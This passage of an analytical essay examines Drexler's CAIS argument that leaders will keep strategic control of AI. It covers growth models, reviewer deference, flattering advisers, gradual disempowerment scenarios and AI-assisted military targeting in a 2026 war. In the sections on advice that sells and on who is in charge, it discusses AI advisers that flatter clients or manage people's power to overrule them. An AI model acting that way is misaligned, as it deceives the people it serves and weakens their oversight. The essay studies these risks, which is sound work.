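Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma tried values of ω from 1 to 10. Unlike Tool World, an economy with AI agents can grow by adding more of them. If it gained as many agents as it had workers, each as productive as one person, its output would immediately be multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%.

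Likewise, in research, a human with AI tools counts as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers, while each AI researcher in Agent World counts as 1 to 20. More researchers produce more ideas, which raise A, although ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). By 2045 its GDP was, on average, about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few explosive runs account for much of that figure. At the average growth rates of 5.8% and 2.0%, the ratio would be only about 2.1. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by about 0.1 points a year, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma calculated that Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for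 the lost growth.

These numbers measure what is lost by keeping people in all the work, as Tool World does, but Drexler's CAIS automates the work and leaves people only the strategic choices. In Sytsma's equations, Drexler's economy would therefore have a large N, like Agent World. If human choice of strategy slowed its growth by 3%, from 5.8% a year to about 5.6%, then after 20 years it would be about 3% smaller than an economy run entirely by agents, and still about twice the size of Tool World.

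The model also assumes that people have solved the problem of making AI agents safe and aligned with human interests. That removes the risk that, in Drexler's argument, gives leaders a reason to keep making strategic decisions themselves. Sytsma also models a single economy with no rivals, so a difference in growth between his two worlds doesn't measure what one state would lose to another.

His results suggest that the loss depends on how many decisions people keep. Growth accelerated dramatically only where AI agents made up at least 90% of researchers, while economies with a share between 10% and 50% gained little. A country might therefore lose very little by leaving only its broad strategy to people, but could miss most of the growth if it kept people in much of its everyday research.

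## Does a person who picks from an AI's options still decide?

A board that always approves its AI adviser's first choice is at almost no disadvantage to its rivals, but it may have stopped deciding anything. Ngo and Shah argued about this in the comments under Ngo's 2019 essay on Drexler's report, mostly over what a person in the board's position would still be doing.

### The redundant chief executive

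In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo imagined a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI system and leaves another to carry it out. If she can't improve on either system's work, the company has no reason to keep her. Ngo expected companies to merge such systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal like maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, although Drexler argues in Section 27 that there is little incentive for it.

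Shah replied that a company with an AI chief executive wouldn't gain much over one that kept a person in the job, because an AI adviser could do most of the thinking and the person would only have to check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows after checking for things like a closed road. He weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped with problems like cancer and global poverty.

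Ngo thought that being "in the loop" in this sense was irrelevant, because the AI would be acting on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to a chief executive and the people to the board. Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

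Shah makes a good case that the check takes little effort, and Ngo is right that this is because the person does so little. The comparison with boards supports both points. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and an executive who knows this will avoid plans they would hate, so they influence strategy without writing any. But directors can also follow a human executive's reasoning and compare her with other candidates. Ngo doubted that anyone could tell whether a successful AI chief executive cared about its limits or was only constrained for now by public opinion. Shah accepted that such a system would be risky.

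A person who picks from an AI's options still decides as long as the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something else. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a similar condition from research on meaningful human control, that the system must respond to people's reasons and not merely to their signals. Pressing "approve" is one such signal. A driver who follows Google Maps at every turn still chose the destination. A board that hasn't refused a plan in ten years may also be in control, provided that a change in its aims would change the plans.

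### Who writes the menu

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list capacities that make up agency, including representing the situation and the available actions, having goals, estimating the value of each action, and selecting one. When a board uses an AI adviser, the adviser describes the situation, proposes the actions and makes most of the estimates, while the board sets the goals and selects an action. If the estimates clearly favor one action, the board's selection is nearly automatic.

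The adviser can therefore determine the result without manipulating anyone. In the earlier example of a firm entering a new market, the $90 million plan dropped off the list because the adviser put its risk of failure at 6%, compared with 4% for a cheaper plan. If the true risk was 3%, the owners lost an option they might have preferred, and they couldn't tell that from the remaining list.

Several advisers would help, as Drexler suggests. If each of three advisers has a 20% chance of leaving out a good plan, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three always leave out the same plans, the chance stays at 20%. For a board that buys its three advisers from companies with similar training methods, the chance may be closer to 20%.

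### When reviewers stop checking

As the adviser gets better, a reviewer has to spend more time for each mistake caught. If an adviser makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 50, and a reviewer spends two days on each plan and catches half the mistakes, the firm spends 200 days of review per mistake caught. If the adviser errs in only one plan out of 500, the figure rises to 2,000 days. Cutting the review may then be sensible, at least for anyone who considers only the next plan.

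*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes where such decisions could lead. Institutions remove human deliberation because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, and people then lose the ability to judge what the AI systems do, and finally the ability to contest it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats the adviser's influence as growing over time, and relates it to research on habits and the cost of switching suppliers. As a hypothetical example, a board that at first refuses half of its adviser's recommendations, and whose refusal rate falls by a tenth every quarter, would accept 94% of them after five years without ever having decided to stop refusing.

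The scores in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (73% for the AI alone, 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI) already point to a good deal of deference. If people took the AI's answer on a random share d of the questions and relied on themselves for the rest, then

73d + 55(1 − d) = 69

and d is about 78%. The true share could be lower, since people may have had some sense of when the AI was wrong. But they would have scored 73% by copying every answer, so a competition based on those scores would have rewarded them for giving up the rest of their judgment too. Copying is costly when the AI is wrong, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues found with their consultants.

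Neither result shows that people lost control of their goals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Deferring isn't a problem in itself, but people who defer may lose control if they end up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. A board can accept an adviser's forecast of next year's steel price and still control its decision. If it also accepts the adviser's judgment of how much risk shareholders should bear, it gives up the part of the decision that Drexler most wants people to keep.

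A board might choose only four major plans a year, so it can spend a week on each, which people who review hundreds of cases can't do. But if one plan in 50 contains a serious mistake, the board will come across such a mistake only about every twelve years, which is too seldom to learn whether its checks work.

### Advice that sells

In Section 25.7 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler warns that if AI developers compete and measure success by demand, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". He compares such advice to news stories that spread regardless of truth and, in Section 26.7, to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. He adds there that effective human oversight isn't enough to prevent enormous problems, because systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results.

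This weakens Section 27's inference that AI systems able to make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Developers could build the neutral adviser that Drexler describes, but clients might prefer another one. A company that adopts a five-year plan and renews its adviser's contract every year will renew it four times before the plan ends. Each time, it will have some early results to go on, but much of its judgment will rest on how convincing the advice sounded.

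Competition among clients works against flattering advisers, because a company that pays for flattery should eventually lose to one that pays for sound advice. How long that takes depends on how soon bad advice shows up in the results. It shows up within hours in high-frequency trading, but may take years in strategy. That delay gives leaders time to choose, but it also lets a bad adviser keep its customers longer.

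Drexler expects the main concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power. He thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need to use AI to reach large audiences. This concern seems more relevant to voters than to boards, which can test an AI adviser on past decisions before they use it.

*The Veto Variable* adds that people could end up with control in name only even without competition. It may be rational for an AI system that aims at people's welfare to manage their power to overrule it, because a veto can interfere with its efforts to help them. Drexler's training method removes that motive for a single piece of advice, but it is unclear whether it does so for plans that people review repeatedly.

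### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) brings many of these worries together in a scenario that it contrasts with a sudden AI takeover. In this scenario, AI replaces human labour and thinking bit by bit in the economy, culture and government, and people's influence shrinks along with their role, without any person or machine having to plan it. Companies with strict human oversight lose to companies without it. States depend less on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to serve them. Politicians still pass the laws, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

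The argument mainly challenges Drexler's premise in Section 27.7 that leaders will choose to keep their authority. Drexler imagines a leader who could hand over a major decision and declines, but in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, that choice may never come up. A minister lets an AI system summarise the evidence, later lets it draft the options, and eventually stops employing the staff who questioned the drafts. If each step leaves her with 95% of the influence she had before, she has 36% left after 20 steps, though her formal authority hasn't changed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces, which might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests long-term studies to catch the trend earlier. Counting how often officers reject the AI's proposals would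 be a start, though a falling count could also mean that the proposals had improved.

In online discussion of the paper, one defender also attacked Drexler's premise about speed, without naming him. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, the defender wrote, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide thoughtfully is committing suicide. The defender imagined two groups, one that tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible and another that adds the condition that its people stay in charge, and concluded that the first would win. A critic answered that the second group's AI could pursue power in the same way and defer to people only about how to use the resources in the long run.

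They disagreed about whether the condition puts the second group at a lasting disadvantage. If the group loses 1% of its relative power every week, it is 41% behind after a year. If the condition only delays the group by a month at the start, the group may stay a month behind and fall no further. The critic's version sets the group back only slightly, but it leaves people in charge of very little until the contest is over.

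In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, another critic, also expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. He points out that owners of capital will still receive its income when their labour is worthless, and that they could compete by letting AI systems make money without oversight. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned with them. Truthful advisers would warn these leaders, who would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

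He describes the leaders' problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. Let two states each get 3 a year if both keep people in charge and 1 if neither does. A state that drops its people while the other keeps them gets 5 that year, after which neither trusts the other again. If each state values next year at δ times this year, keeping the agreement pays when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

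which means δ must be at least one half. Most governments care about next year at least that much. But the agreement fails if one year's lead is enough to win for good. It also requires each state to see whether the other is keeping its side, and from outside, a president who decides looks much like a president who signs whatever the AI recommends.

Davidson agrees with Drexler only in part. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, and compares human leaders of the future to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He thinks people can keep their wealth and formal power without continuing to make the decisions. He also found the scenario more convincing than he expected when he tried to defend it. In the version he defended, people buy AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger, much as Drexler warned in 25.7.

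Kulveit replied to Davidson that a person can keep formal power while losing real power. British officials do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them, and Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution more than the person nominally in charge. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. The objection is good as an account of how monarchs lost power, but it doesn't rule out a quieter loss for a leader who never tries to overrule the system.

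Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, for whom a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. This is a reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the result, since Jedlička expects major social conflict, and people who rebel against AI in government may not regain their influence.

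### Will organisations keep control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view is much closer to Drexler's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. On their view, organisations have their own reasons to keep control, so a company can pay people to supervise AI without acting against its interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far larger changes.

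In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

Strategy is among the most open-ended tasks. If the chasm persists, leaders have more to add to an AI's strategic advice than to its code or its proofs, and competing organisations have less reason to take them out of the decision. The same chasm makes bad advice harder to spot, because leaders can't verify a five-year plan in advance either. And if most jobs become AI control, the question about reviewers applies to most of the workforce, since an organisation can employ thousands of people to supervise AI and still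 get very little supervision from them.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has already tested how meaningful human approval is at high speed. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

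The cause of that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

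A single officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours, without sleep, would have had about 86 seconds for each. If 25 officers were on duty at any time, each would have had about 36 minutes per target, and they might have vetted many of the targets before the war began. The pace alone therefore can't show whether approval was a real choice. That depends on how many people reviewed the targets, what they could look at besides the system's own summary, and whether they ever rejected one.

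More time might not have saved the school. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who studied the same file for an hour could have approved the same strike. To prevent it, someone would have had to consult a newer photograph or listen to a warning. If the reports of ignored warnings are true, people had grounds to refuse, and the strike was a failure of human judgment as well as of information.

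Targeting fits poorly into Drexler's division between tactics and strategy. Going to war with Iran was a strategic decision, and guiding a missile in flight is a tactical one. Choosing a building to bomb falls in between. A building doesn't move, so an hour's delay usually loses little, and the hurry comes from the pace of the campaign, which commanders set. By Drexler's test, then, the choice isn't clearly tactical. But picking one target out of a thousand isn't a high-level choice of aims either.

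Drexler predicts in Section 27.7 that senior leaders will keep their authority, and nothing in these reports contradicts that. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision is also compatible with the prediction. But we can't learn from either how much choice the officers who approved the targets still exercised. Drexler's prediction is about senior leaders, and the decision that mattered most to the children in the school at Minab was probably made several levels below them.
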